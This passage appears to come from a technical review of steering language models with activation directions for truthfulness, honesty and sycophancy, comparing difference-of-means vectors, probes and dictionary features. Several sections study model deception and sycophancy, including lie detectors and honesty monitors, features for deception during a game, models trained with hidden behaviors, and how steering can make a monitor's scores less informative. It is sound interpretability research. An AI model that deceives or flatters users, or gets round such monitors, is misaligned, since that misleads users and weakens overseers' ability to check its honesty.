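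| Probe | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The difference of means improved the score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe, but it also disturbed unrelated predictions more than four times as much. Some of its advantage may therefore arise because it can be applied more strongly, which Li and colleagues also noticed, rather than because it improves the score more at the same level of disturbance.

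These results concern truth more than honesty, because a model can fail TruthfulQA by repeating misconceptions it believes. But a probe on the best attention head identified true answers with 83 percent accuracy, and the model gave true answers far less often than that, so some of its errors probably weren't due to missing knowledge.

### Steering a true-or-false judgment

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler material, such as statements that a city is in a certain country, and steered the residual stream of Llama 2 13B and 70B. They found where to intervene by swapping activations between prompts with true and false statements and checking which swaps changed the model's true-or-false answer. One group of influential activations was around the period that ends the statement.

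The test prompt contained two labeled examples and then a new claim about the meaning of a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:". The outcome was the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Marks and Tegmark added the vector to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. For false statements, the normalized effect is

(D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

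where D_true and D_false are the average outcomes without steering. If true statements average 0.6 and false ones −0.4, and steering raises the false ones to 0.45, the effect is 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

None of the vectors came from statements about Spanish words. The table compares vectors from statements about cities, including negated ones, with vectors from nonfactual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word:

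| Training text and direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities: difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities: logistic probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely text: difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely text: logistic probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The difference of means was far more effective than the probe in the 13B model, but in the 70B model its advantage was smaller, and the probe was slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false. A direction for likely text also worked surprisingly well. In the Spanish test set, truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.95, so steering towards likely text could easily look like steering towards truth. This confusion is less likely with the city statements, because the negated ones are usually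 true when their wording is improbable.

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result for the difference of means from city statements in the 13B model, with effects of 0.88 and 0.98 compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97. This is good evidence that the vector strongly changes the model's judgments. The reproduction doesn't confirm that the difference of means steers better than the probe, because it didn't repeat the intervention with the probe.

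That ranking depends partly on how Marks and Tegmark set the vectors' lengths. They scaled each vector so that adding it changes the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For a probe direction ŵ of length 1, the scaled vector has length ŵ·Δ, which is the length of Δ times the cosine between the two directions. Its component along Δ is the length of Δ times the cosine squared. If the effect were proportional to that component, a cosine of about 0.6 would be enough to explain the gap between 0.33 and 0.85, since the component would be only 0.36 times as long as Δ.

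### A conflicting result from 48 pairings

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found the opposite ranking. They tested 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word definitions, for 48 model-dataset pairs. The difference of means had the weakest effect of the four directions they steered with.

They intervened before the statement was complete. Given "The city of Riga is in", they shifted the activation at the last token and measured how the probability of the correct ending changed, compared with that of a random ending of the same length. They pushed both towards truth and away from it, and calculated

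(c₊ − c₋) − (r₊ − r₋),

where c and r are the changes in log-probability for the correct and random endings, and the signs show the direction of the push. If c₊ is 0.3, c₋ is −0.2, r₊ is 0.1 and r₋ is 0, the result is 0.4. Subtracting the random ending's change removes any effect that steering has on words in general.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided this number by the leftover variation in their statistical fit, took the absolute value and pooled the results. They set the dose at one or three standard deviations of each probe's scores. For each pairing, they tried the five layers where the probe classified best and kept the one with the median effect.

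| Direction | Effect at dose 1 | Effect at dose 3 | Significant pairings at dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.068 | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine | 0.253 | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.329 | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL | 0.350 | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

The support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates groups by the widest possible gap. TTPD, an earlier method, accounts separately for whether a statement is negated. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed sAwMIL, which uses every token of a statement and learns which ones carry the signal.

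Because the table uses absolute values, a direction that makes correct endings less likely counts as much as one that makes them more likely. The table therefore shows how strongly each direction affects correct endings in particular, but not how reliably it steers towards the truth.

### What could reconcile the two results

The most important difference is probably the outcome. Marks and Tegmark changed how a model judges a statement it has already read, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad changed which statement it writes next. A direction could encode whether the preceding sentence is true without influencing the choice of the next word, so both findings could be correct.

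The place of intervention also differs. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built the difference of means from the last token of complete statements, then added it before the statement had a truth value. This mismatch can't fully explain why the difference of means steered weakly, because they also trained the support vector machine and TTPD on the last token, and both steered better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose layers by classification accuracy, whereas Marks and Tegmark looked for activations that affected the output.

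Steering strength may also matter. In the reproduction, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the full difference of means at seven layers and two token positions. These additions accumulate, so the total shift at the last layer steered could be about seven times that difference. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered one token at one layer. When they tripled the strength, the effect of the difference of means more than doubled, while the other effects rose by 25 to 32 percent. The effect of sAwMIL went from 5.1 times that of the difference of means to 2.8 times, and the gap might shrink further at higher strengths.

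Their doses are also hard to compare between methods. If they didn't first scale the weight vectors to length 1, doubling a probe's weights would double both the direction and the spread of scores it is multiplied by, making the added vector four times as long. For the difference of means, their algorithm calculates scores with the covariance-corrected vector Σ⁻¹Δ but returns Δ as the direction, so the spread of those scores isn't the spread of activations along Δ.

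The directions also came from different contrasts. The difference of means and TTPD separated true statements from false ones, while the support vector machine and sAwMIL separated true statements from false ones and from statements about invented places, medicines and words. Part of the advantage of the last two methods could come from learning to detect whether the model's training data covered a statement's subject.

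Testing all of these directions on both outcomes, at equal length and in the same models, would show which of these differences matter. So far, there is good evidence that the difference of means strongly affects true-or-false judgments, but not that it works better than probes.

### General and domain-specific truth directions

Models may also represent truth along more than one direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have some directions that track truth across many domains, some that work in only one, and others in between. They trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others but was close to chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on two kinds of lying.

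In one of these, the model tells users what they want to hear. In the other, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count true statements as the lies. A probe that tracked only literal truth would rank these examples almost backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked honesty in this sense would score near 1. The result was 0.55, which fits neither description. It is also debatable whether following an instruction to pretend is honest.

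Training on all the domains together produced a probe that worked on all of them, so a general direction exists even though the narrower probes didn't find it. To isolate both kinds of direction, Ying and colleagues used a two-stage procedure:

1. Train a probe on all domains, remove the component of every activation along its direction, and train another on what is left. Repeating this gives several perpendicular general directions.
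2. With the general directions removed, train probes on one domain at a time.

The full version also removed directions shared by only some of the domains. The remaining probes stayed accurate in their own domain and were near chance in most others. In a separate test, removing the information about one type of truth made probes for other types fail on some domains but not others, though they stayed accurate in their own. This suggests that many directions are each shared by a few domains.

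Ordinary cosine similarity was a poor guide to which probes would transfer. Ying and colleagues obtained much better predictions from

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success at predicting classification isn't surprising. It says less about steering. Differences between probes along axes where activations hardly vary don't affect the scores, but adding the probes' vectors still pushes the model along those axes.

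Ying and colleagues tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 percent. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, which lowers those odds by about 7 percent.

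The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. The effective domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. Effects were largest when the model already favored the correct answer and very small when it favored the wrong one, so steering changed its confidence more than its choices.

The test was factual, which favored directions from factual domains. The direction for sycophantic lying did even more harm than the general one, and *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) likewise found that truthfulness and resistance to user pressure respond to different directions. The test used one small model, one layer and one strength, so it is modest evidence that general directions steer worse. Ying and colleagues also chose their probe settings for detection, and these included a very weak penalty, which can produce poor steering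 directions, as explained earlier.

### Using one direction to monitor and to steer

Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may combine several domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific ones affect the output. Suppose the general direction is the sum of five perpendicular directions of equal length, scaled to length 1. Its cosine with each is 1/√5, or 0.45. A monitor that uses it can detect a change along any of the five. But when it is used for steering, its component along the direction that matters for a particular task is only 45 percent of its length, and it also pushes along the other four. If one of those is harmful, like the sycophancy direction in the factual test, the overall effect can be negative.

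Steering along the monitored direction also makes the monitor less informative. If w is the monitor's direction and v the steering direction, the score after steering is

w·(h + αv) = w·h + αw·v.

When w and v are the same vector of length 1, steering raises every score by α, whether or not the model becomes more honest. Computing the score before adding the steering vector avoids this direct effect, but later tokens still depend on activations that steering has changed. Checking the generated text, or using a monitor built from different examples, gives more independent evidence that steering worked.

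Herbster and colleagues show that one probe direction can nevertheless both pick out dishonest tokens and shift them, as it does in their selective methods. The direction came only from the reports about past failures, but steering with it raised scores on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and reduced deception in the social deduction game *Among Us*. It also doubled the rate at which hidden behaviors were uncovered on AuditBench, a test using models trained to have them.

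This doesn't contradict the results on general directions, because Herbster and colleagues mainly tested whether a model disclosed what it knew, not whether it answered factual questions correctly. Their probe in Llama was also nearly parallel to the difference of means, so it was less likely than most probes to steer poorly. *Position* notes that a direction that fails to steer can still be useful for detection, though the failure weakens the claim that the model uses that direction.

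### Dictionary features for deception

Few published studies steer the same model with both dictionary features for deception or honesty and a difference of means or a probe. Studies of the features alone give reasons to distrust their labels. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) adjusted over 100 hand-picked features in Llama 3.3 70B, including one labeled "tactical deception", during a game that gives models a reason to lie. In a separate test with published dictionaries for Gemma, features related to deception did not activate on obvious examples of lying. Turning down a feature that is inactive during a lie can't prevent the lie.

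*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) selected features by their effects instead. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce a layer's computation rather than its activations. The experiment added or subtracted five times a feature's activity and kept 112 features that changed whether the model revealed a secret key. It counted any reply that withheld the key as deceptive. But a model can keep a secret by openly declining to share it, so some of these features may control refusal or confidentiality. Subtracting five times a feature's activity also leaves it at minus four times its original value, far outside its normal range.

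Features can still detect lies when combined. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) trained a logistic classifier on the activity of 1,598 SAE features whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". It caught most lies while wrongly flagging as few as 0.1 percent of honest replies, but catching more than 99 percent of lies meant wrongly flagging over 10 percent of honest replies. The classifier learned from labeled examples how much weight to give each feature, so its success doesn't show that the individual descriptions are accurate. The paper didn't use these features for steering.

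Llama 3.3 70B would suit a direct comparison because Herbster and colleagues' honesty direction, Ying and colleagues' main truth probes and the features in *The Secret Agenda* all come from that model. A study could rebuild the directions at the SAE's layer and test them alongside the features labeled for deception, at equal strength, on the self-report prompts. This would show whether any of those features affect the same behavior as the directions.

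## Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an even looser label than honesty. It covers echoing users' opinions, agreeing with their false claims, abandoning correct answers when challenged, and flattering them. A direction built from examples of one of these behaviors may have little effect on another.

### Behaviors that share the name

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers on sycophancy. Of these, 44 studied models that openly accept a user's error about something checkable, 30 studied open agreement with opinions, and 12 studied praise for the user's abilities or work. Some papers fall into more than one group. In the paper's survey of 106 experts, about 94 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about whether it includes behavior such as softening criticism.

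Sycophancy benchmarks that test different behaviors can rank models in opposite orders. Ye and colleagues report that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models abandon answers under pressure. It was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures emotional validation, vague guidance and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing. The two benchmarks may have tested different versions of Gemini, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split within one model. Between the base and final versions of SmolLM3 3B, the rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 66 to 43 percent, while agreement with users' opinions rose from 71 to 92 percent. If a single tendency produced both behaviors, we would expect them to rise or fall together.

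Agreement isn't a reliable sign of sycophancy either. Myra Cheng (2025) gives the example of a user who thinks they did something wrong. A model that reassures them contradicts what they said, but may still be flattering them. Conversely, *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's statement can be valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally.

### Separating agreement from praise

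In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built separate difference-of-means directions for three behaviors. Suppose a model can calculate that 18 − 12 is 6. Agreeing with a user who claims that it is 5 is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with a user who claims that it is 6 is genuine agreement. The third behavior is exaggerated praise, such as telling the user that they are brilliant, whether or not their answer is correct.

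In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers but 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviors averaged 1.0 point.

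Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophantic and genuine agreement separately. But the two also differ in whether the model's answer is true, and this could produce the same geometry. Suppose the activations have one component for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular one for giving a true answer, with the truth component k times as long. Each direction contrasts one behavior with all other examples. If the four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, the sycophantic direction is proportional to (1, −k) and the genuine one to (1, k). Their cosine is

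(1 − k²) / (1 + k²).

This value is 1 if the layer represents only agreement and 0 if it represents agreement and truth equally strongly. The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 is therefore what we would expect if truth becomes available only in later layers.

The same two components could explain the selective steering. When the user's claim is false, agreeing means giving a false answer, so both parts of the sycophantic direction push towards agreement. When the claim is true, the two parts push in opposite directions and may cancel out. Genuine agreement also could not increase in this test, because the unsteered model already accepted every correct claim. The results show that agreement with false claims can be separated from agreement with true ones, but explaining them doesn't require a special mechanism for sycophantic agreement.

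The evidence that praise is separate is stronger, because the researchers varied praise independently of whether the answer was correct. A vector built from a mixture of praise and agreement could still change both. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Such a mixture would explain how earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" without separating its parts.

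### Transfer between factual and opinion sycophancy

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) divides agreement further, into agreement about facts and agreement about opinions. In each conversation, the assistant either corrects a user's false claim or challenges a user's strong opinion. The user then objects with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong", and the model either gives in or holds its position. The study collected 500 examples of each outcome for each model and kind of conversation.

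They trained logistic probes and computed difference-of-means vectors on one kind of conversation, then tested them on both. The table gives the probes' AUROC, the measure on which 0.5 is chance, and the largest change in the sycophancy rate that steering produced, in percentage points:

| Built from → tested on | Gemma 3 12B: probe | Gemma: steering | Llama 3.1 8B: probe | Llama: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
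| Factual → factual | 0.98 | 68 | 0.91 | 22 |
| Opinion → factual | 0.87 | 64 | 0.70 | 11 |
| Opinion → opinion | 0.93 | 80 | 0.92 | 59 |
| Factual → opinion | 0.91 | 82 | 0.61 | 19 |

In Gemma, both the probes and the vectors transferred well, and the two vectors had a cosine of 0.84. In Llama, transfer was much weaker and the cosine was −0.11. Whether factual and opinion sycophancy share a direction therefore seems to depend on the model. Both methods indicate a more unified representation in Gemma, although Baez and colleagues did not steer with the probes.

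The wording of the replies might explain some of this. Baez and colleagues recorded activations at the end of each reply, after the model had given in or refused to. In Gemma, a classifier using only the words of the replies reached an AUROC of 0.97 for factual conversations and 0.91 for opinion conversations, almost as high as the probes. In the published examples of Gemma giving in, the replies open with some version of "You're right" in both kinds of conversation. If that is typical, the shared direction in Gemma may partly represent a stock apology. In Llama, the words alone gave 0.88 and 0.84, so its probes captured more information that word counts missed.

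Baez and colleagues also applied both vectors at once in Llama, with a separate coefficient for each. The lowest sycophancy rates they reached without too many unclear replies were 9 percent for facts and 7 percent for opinions. With a single vector built from both kinds of conversation, the lowest rates were 11 and 14 percent. Some of the improvement may come from having two coefficients to tune instead of one.

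### Contrasting answers and contrasting beliefs

Different examples can give nearly the same direction if the contrast stays the same. Yang and colleagues built one vector from 450 items and another from 300 different items. Each item gave a short biography of the user that included an opinion, asked a related question and ended with an answer that either agreed with or opposed that opinion. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was between 0.89 and 0.96 in every model version tested. This is good evidence that the direction doesn't depend much on the particular items, but it might still depend on their format, which was the same in both sets.

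Steering with these vectors also affected free-form replies to 20 new prompts. At the highest strength, a judge's sycophancy rating rose from 23 to 50 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3 8B. In OLMo 3 7B, adding the vector hardly changed the rating, but subtracting it lowered the rating from 27 to 16.

Changing the contrast can change what the vector represents. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, distinguish a contrast between forced answers from a contrast between prompts with and without the user's belief. Here is an example of each:

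| Contrast | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "I'm a nurse and I think taxes are too high. Are taxes too high? (A) Yes (B) No. Answer: A" | "I'm a nurse and I think taxes are too high. Are taxes too high? (A) Yes (B) No. Answer: B" |
| Belief | "I'm a nurse and I think taxes are too high. Are taxes too high? (A) Yes (B) No. Answer: A" | "Are taxes too high? (A) Yes (B) No. Answer: A" |

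The answer contrast is the one that contrastive activation addition uses. Hassani and colleagues object that it may mix sycophancy with the representation of the answer itself. The belief contrast avoids this by keeping the answer fixed, but it has a problem of its own. Let a be the change in the activation from giving answer A instead of B, o the change from stating the opinion, and g any further change when the answer agrees with a stated opinion. The answer contrast is then

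a + g.

The belief contrast is o + g if the fixed answer agrees with the opinion and o if it doesn't. With equal numbers of both, the average is

o + g/2.

Only g represents agreeing with the user. Making A the agreeing answer in half of the items can remove the effect of the letter from the answer contrast, but the effect of the answer's meaning may remain. The belief contrast still contains o, which is present even when the model disagrees. If a cancels out completely, and o and g are perpendicular and equally long, the two contrasts have a cosine of only 0.45. To isolate g, one could compute the answer contrast with and without the stated opinion and subtract one from the other. Hassani and colleagues' data include the four kinds of prompt this requires.

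One study measured how much stating a belief changed the model's preference, rather than counting how often the model agreed. If the agreeing answer's score exceeds the other's by 1.5 with the belief and 0.2 without it, the "belief push" is 1.3. The study then edited the components that carried this effect in three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward subnetworks. Subtracting a fixed amount of the belief direction removed 31 to 42 percent of the push, while subtracting an amount proportional to the activation's component along that direction removed 60 to 87 percent.

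Both edits used the belief direction, including the one labeled contrastive activation addition, so these results don't show which contrast steers better. Removing o might also work by hiding the user's opinion from later layers, without changing how the model responds to opinions it does detect. Asking the edited model what the user believes would help test this.

Comparing raw activations instead of differences can hide the distinction between behaviors. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), activations for the same situation under different sycophantic personas had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 because the situation dominated them. The paper therefore subtracts the activation under a neutral persona. This removes the shared content, but using the same baseline for every persona can also make the differences look more alike, as it did for the refusal categories.

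### Steering without examples of sycophancy

A vector can also reduce sycophancy even if it wasn't built from a contrast about sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge with a vector from contrastive activation addition, built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. Each role vector is the difference between a model's average activation when it plays the role and when it acts as its default assistant.

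The test used philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion, and measured the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other answer. On average, the vectors for Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate reduced this difference 68 percent as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98 percent as much in Qwen3 32B. Their cosines with the purpose-built vector were all below 0.17 in absolute value.

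In Gemma, the role vectors must reduce agreement through some component other than the one they share with the purpose-built vector, such as one for criticizing arguments. The purpose-built vector points towards sycophancy, and the three role vectors had cosines of zero or more with it. Kelkar and colleagues added the role vectors, so any shared component should have made the model slightly more sycophantic.

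The result in Qwen is harder to interpret, because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy. The role vectors' effects were 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. In Qwen, the purpose-built vector was no more clearly separated from random vectors than the role vectors were. Some of the apparent similarity between the methods may therefore come from Qwen's general sensitivity to disturbance.

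Role names also don't reliably predict a vector's effect on sycophancy. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in both models, but they had to be added in Gemma and subtracted in Qwen. The Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator vectors did not reliably increase it.

### Where a probe can steer

Most of these vectors act on the residual stream. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* tested whether the best place to read sycophancy is also the best place to change it. Sycophancy here meant giving up a correct answer after the user expressed doubt. In Gemma 3 4B, logistic probes detected it with up to 99.6 percent accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3 percent in the feed-forward outputs. Only a few attention heads, mainly in the middle layers, had similarly informative outputs.

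The experiment then added the probe directions at each location, with these results on TruthfulQA:

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B: correct answers given up | Llama 3.2 3B: correct answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in feed-forward outputs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
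| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering the selected heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is much stronger in Llama. The Gemma percentages are consistent with the model giving up 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. In Llama, steering with the residual-stream probe worked no better than steering the heads in a random direction, even though the probe detected the behavior accurately.

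The selected heads attended especially to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology, so changing their outputs may interfere with how that information reaches the next answer. But steering these heads also had a tuning advantage, because the search covered the number of heads as well as the steering strength.

This comparison uses probes at every location, so it doesn't show that the residual stream is a poor place to steer. A difference of means might have steered better there than the probe did, for the same reasons as with other behaviors.

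### A capitulation direction that fails on new questions

High probe accuracy can also be misleading when a dataset contains several versions of each question. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model is about to give up a correct answer. They challenged each answer from Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B in four ways and recorded activations just before the second reply. The models switched to a wrong answer in 42 and 43 percent of cases.

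In a pilot with 52 conversations, a difference of means predicted Qwen's behavior with an AUROC of only 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation. The AUROC was 0.81 on the data used to compute the difference, but the residual stream had 1,536 dimensions, far more than the number of examples, so the direction could overfit.

Aamir and Bin Adil propose four checks before treating such a direction as real:

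1. Hold out whole questions. Conversations about the same question share most of their text, so leaving out only one of them would let the test examples resemble the training ones.
2. Shuffle the labels within each question and repeat the entire calculation, to find out what scores the method produces by chance.
3. Apply the method to a difference known to be present. They used prompts with and without the user's objection.
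4. Set a passing score in advance. They required an AUROC of at least 0.70 that was also more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

The main experiment gave these results:

| Model | Same questions | New questions | Threshold from shuffled labels | Objection present or absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.623 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.708 | 0.548 | 0.581 | 1.000 |

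Neither model reached 0.70. Qwen's best score across its 28 layers, 0.582, narrowly exceeded the threshold from shuffled labels, but choosing the best layer could account for such a small excess.

The prompts differed in length and wording, so the perfect score for detecting an objection shows only that the procedure can detect an obvious difference. It may miss a subtle one. This control closely resembles the belief contrast. It can therefore be possible to tell perfectly from a model's activations whether the user has objected, but almost nothing about whether the model will give in.

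The timing of the measurement may partly explain the conflict with the near-perfect probes in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. The examples in that paper include the model's second answer, which often contains an apology when the model gives in. A probe that reads activations after the apology has a much easier task than one that must predict the reply beforehand.

The negative result covers only one position in the residual stream of two small models. It rests on 48 questions for one model and 40 for the other, on which the model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm. The result doesn't extend to larger models. Aamir and Bin Adil tested those in a separate paper, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, where the three largest of eight models exceeded 0.70. They didn't try steering in the two-model study because the directions had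 failed the checks. The title of that study is stronger than its evidence, because a direction that predicts poorly could still change behavior when added.

### Dictionary features for sycophancy

An SAE offers another way to avoid depending on a single pair of examples. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) selected features that track the degree of sycophancy. They had a model rewrite a neutral reply into three progressively more sycophantic versions and three progressively less sycophantic ones. They kept the features of Llama 3.1 8B whose average activity never fell as the replies moved away from neutral in one direction or the other.

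For comparison, they used features selected by an ordinary contrast. The best classifier on each set of features identified 98.3 percent of replies correctly on the original data. On three new topics, classifiers using the graded features scored 98.3 to 100 percent, and those using the contrastive features scored 90.0 to 96.7 percent. The figures suggest test sets of 60 replies, which would make the gaps one to six replies. The classifiers only had to distinguish neutral replies and the two extremes, which is easier than detecting ordinary sycophancy.

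For steering, Bohacek and colleagues used 50 prompts and the ELEPHANT score, where lower is less sycophantic:

| Method | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt, two versions | 0.33 and 0.37 |
| Persona vector | 0.43 |
| Contrastive features, two versions | 0.45 and 0.47 |
| Graded features, ten versions | 0.33 to 0.48 |

The persona vector comes from average activations on contrasting replies, so it is close to an ordinary difference of means. The best of the ten versions of the graded features scored 0.10 higher than the persona vector, but their average score was 0.40, which is 0.03 lower than the persona vector's. Scores varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.30. Graded selection may help, but choosing the best of ten versions on 50 prompts exaggerates its advantage.

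These features would have been hard to find from their labels. One was labeled as relating to formal greetings in several languages, and another to list markers in German and Russian. The prompts used to select features also targeted a different behavior from the one scored. They came from a dataset about agreement with users' opinions, while ELEPHANT measures emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. The success of some versions suggests that these behaviors share features in Llama, but it doesn't show that the features also control whether the model abandons correct answers.

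Training a probe on SAE features can also make it easier to inspect. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a sycophancy probe trained on SAE features relied on a few large weights, while one trained on the residual stream spread its weight over many dimensions. The SAE probe was less accurate, however.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the method

So far, the choice of behavior and contrast explains more of the measured disagreement between directions than the choice of method does. With the method fixed, directions built from different examples in the same format had cosines of 0.89 or higher. The cosine between the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy was −0.11 in Llama, and the cosine between those for agreement and praise stayed below 0.2 in Qwen.

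The effect of the method itself is harder to estimate, because none of these experiments steers with a probe, a difference of means and a dictionary feature built from the same examples at the same location. Bohacek and colleagues come closest, but they used different examples for their graded features than for the persona vector. The four kinds of prompt in Hassani and colleagues' dataset would allow a better test. Researchers could build each kind of direction from both the answer contrast and the belief contrast, steer at the same layer, and measure belief push, abandonment of correct answers and praise separately.

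## What side effects each kind of direction brings

If two directions target the same behavior, their side effects should match whenever their intended effects do. Suppose a probe direction and a difference-of-means direction for refusal each raise refusals of harmful requests by 30 percentage points. If both also lower math accuracy by 2 points and raise over-refusal by 10, they may well be doing the same thing, but if one lowers math accuracy by 12 points instead, they are different interventions.

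Two vectors that steer refusal can have different side effects and still share a target, because the extra damage could come from a part of one vector that has nothing to do with refusal. Matching side effects are weak evidence of a shared target if almost any vector would do the same damage. The vectors also have to be compared at equal success in steering refusal, because stronger steering usually does more harm whatever the direction.

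### Directions that detect equally well but steer differently

AxBench, the first large comparison of these methods, counts two side effects as part of its steering score. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four sites, two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and gave the supervised methods 144 labeled examples per concept. A language model then rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

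3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent reply that is full of the concept but only loosely relevant (2, 1, 2) scores 1.5, and one that ignores the instruction scores 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

They tested detection separately, on labeled passages. These are the averages over the four sites:

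| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Detection accuracy poorly predicts which of these directions will steer well. The probe and the difference of means detect almost equally well, but the probe's steering score is less than half as high. Choosing the dictionary feature that best separates the labeled examples, rather than the one with the matching label, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

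A single combined score can't show whether two directions target the same behavior, because a direction can score low either by hardly adding the concept or by adding it and ruining the reply. When Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength, relevance fell steadily for every method. The concept rating usually kept rising in the later layers, but in the earlier layers it rose and then fell.

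### Side effects at similar success

SteerScope, the benchmark from *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measures the intended effect and the side effects separately. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. Of the 15 metrics, one measures the concept, eleven measure side effects, and the other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. For each method with adjustable strength, they plotted side effects against the concept rating.

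The side-effect score is the average loss across eleven measures, with each loss divided by that measure's range. A score of 0.10 means an average loss of 10 percent of the range. Directions computed without training on the desired output, such as differences of means and dictionary features, generally had worse scores than trained interventions for the same steering effect.

Every activation method that produced more of the concept than prompting did also caused more side effects. One of these, a trained method from Heyman and Vandeputte's *Steer Like the LLM* that adjusts its strength at every token, raised the concept rating by 1.20 in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with side-effect scores of 0.11 and 0.12. The result for prompting doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and the result held in more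 than 99.8 percent of them. When they drew weights that heavily favored a few measures, it held in 89 percent of sets for the 2B model and 92 percent for the 9B model.

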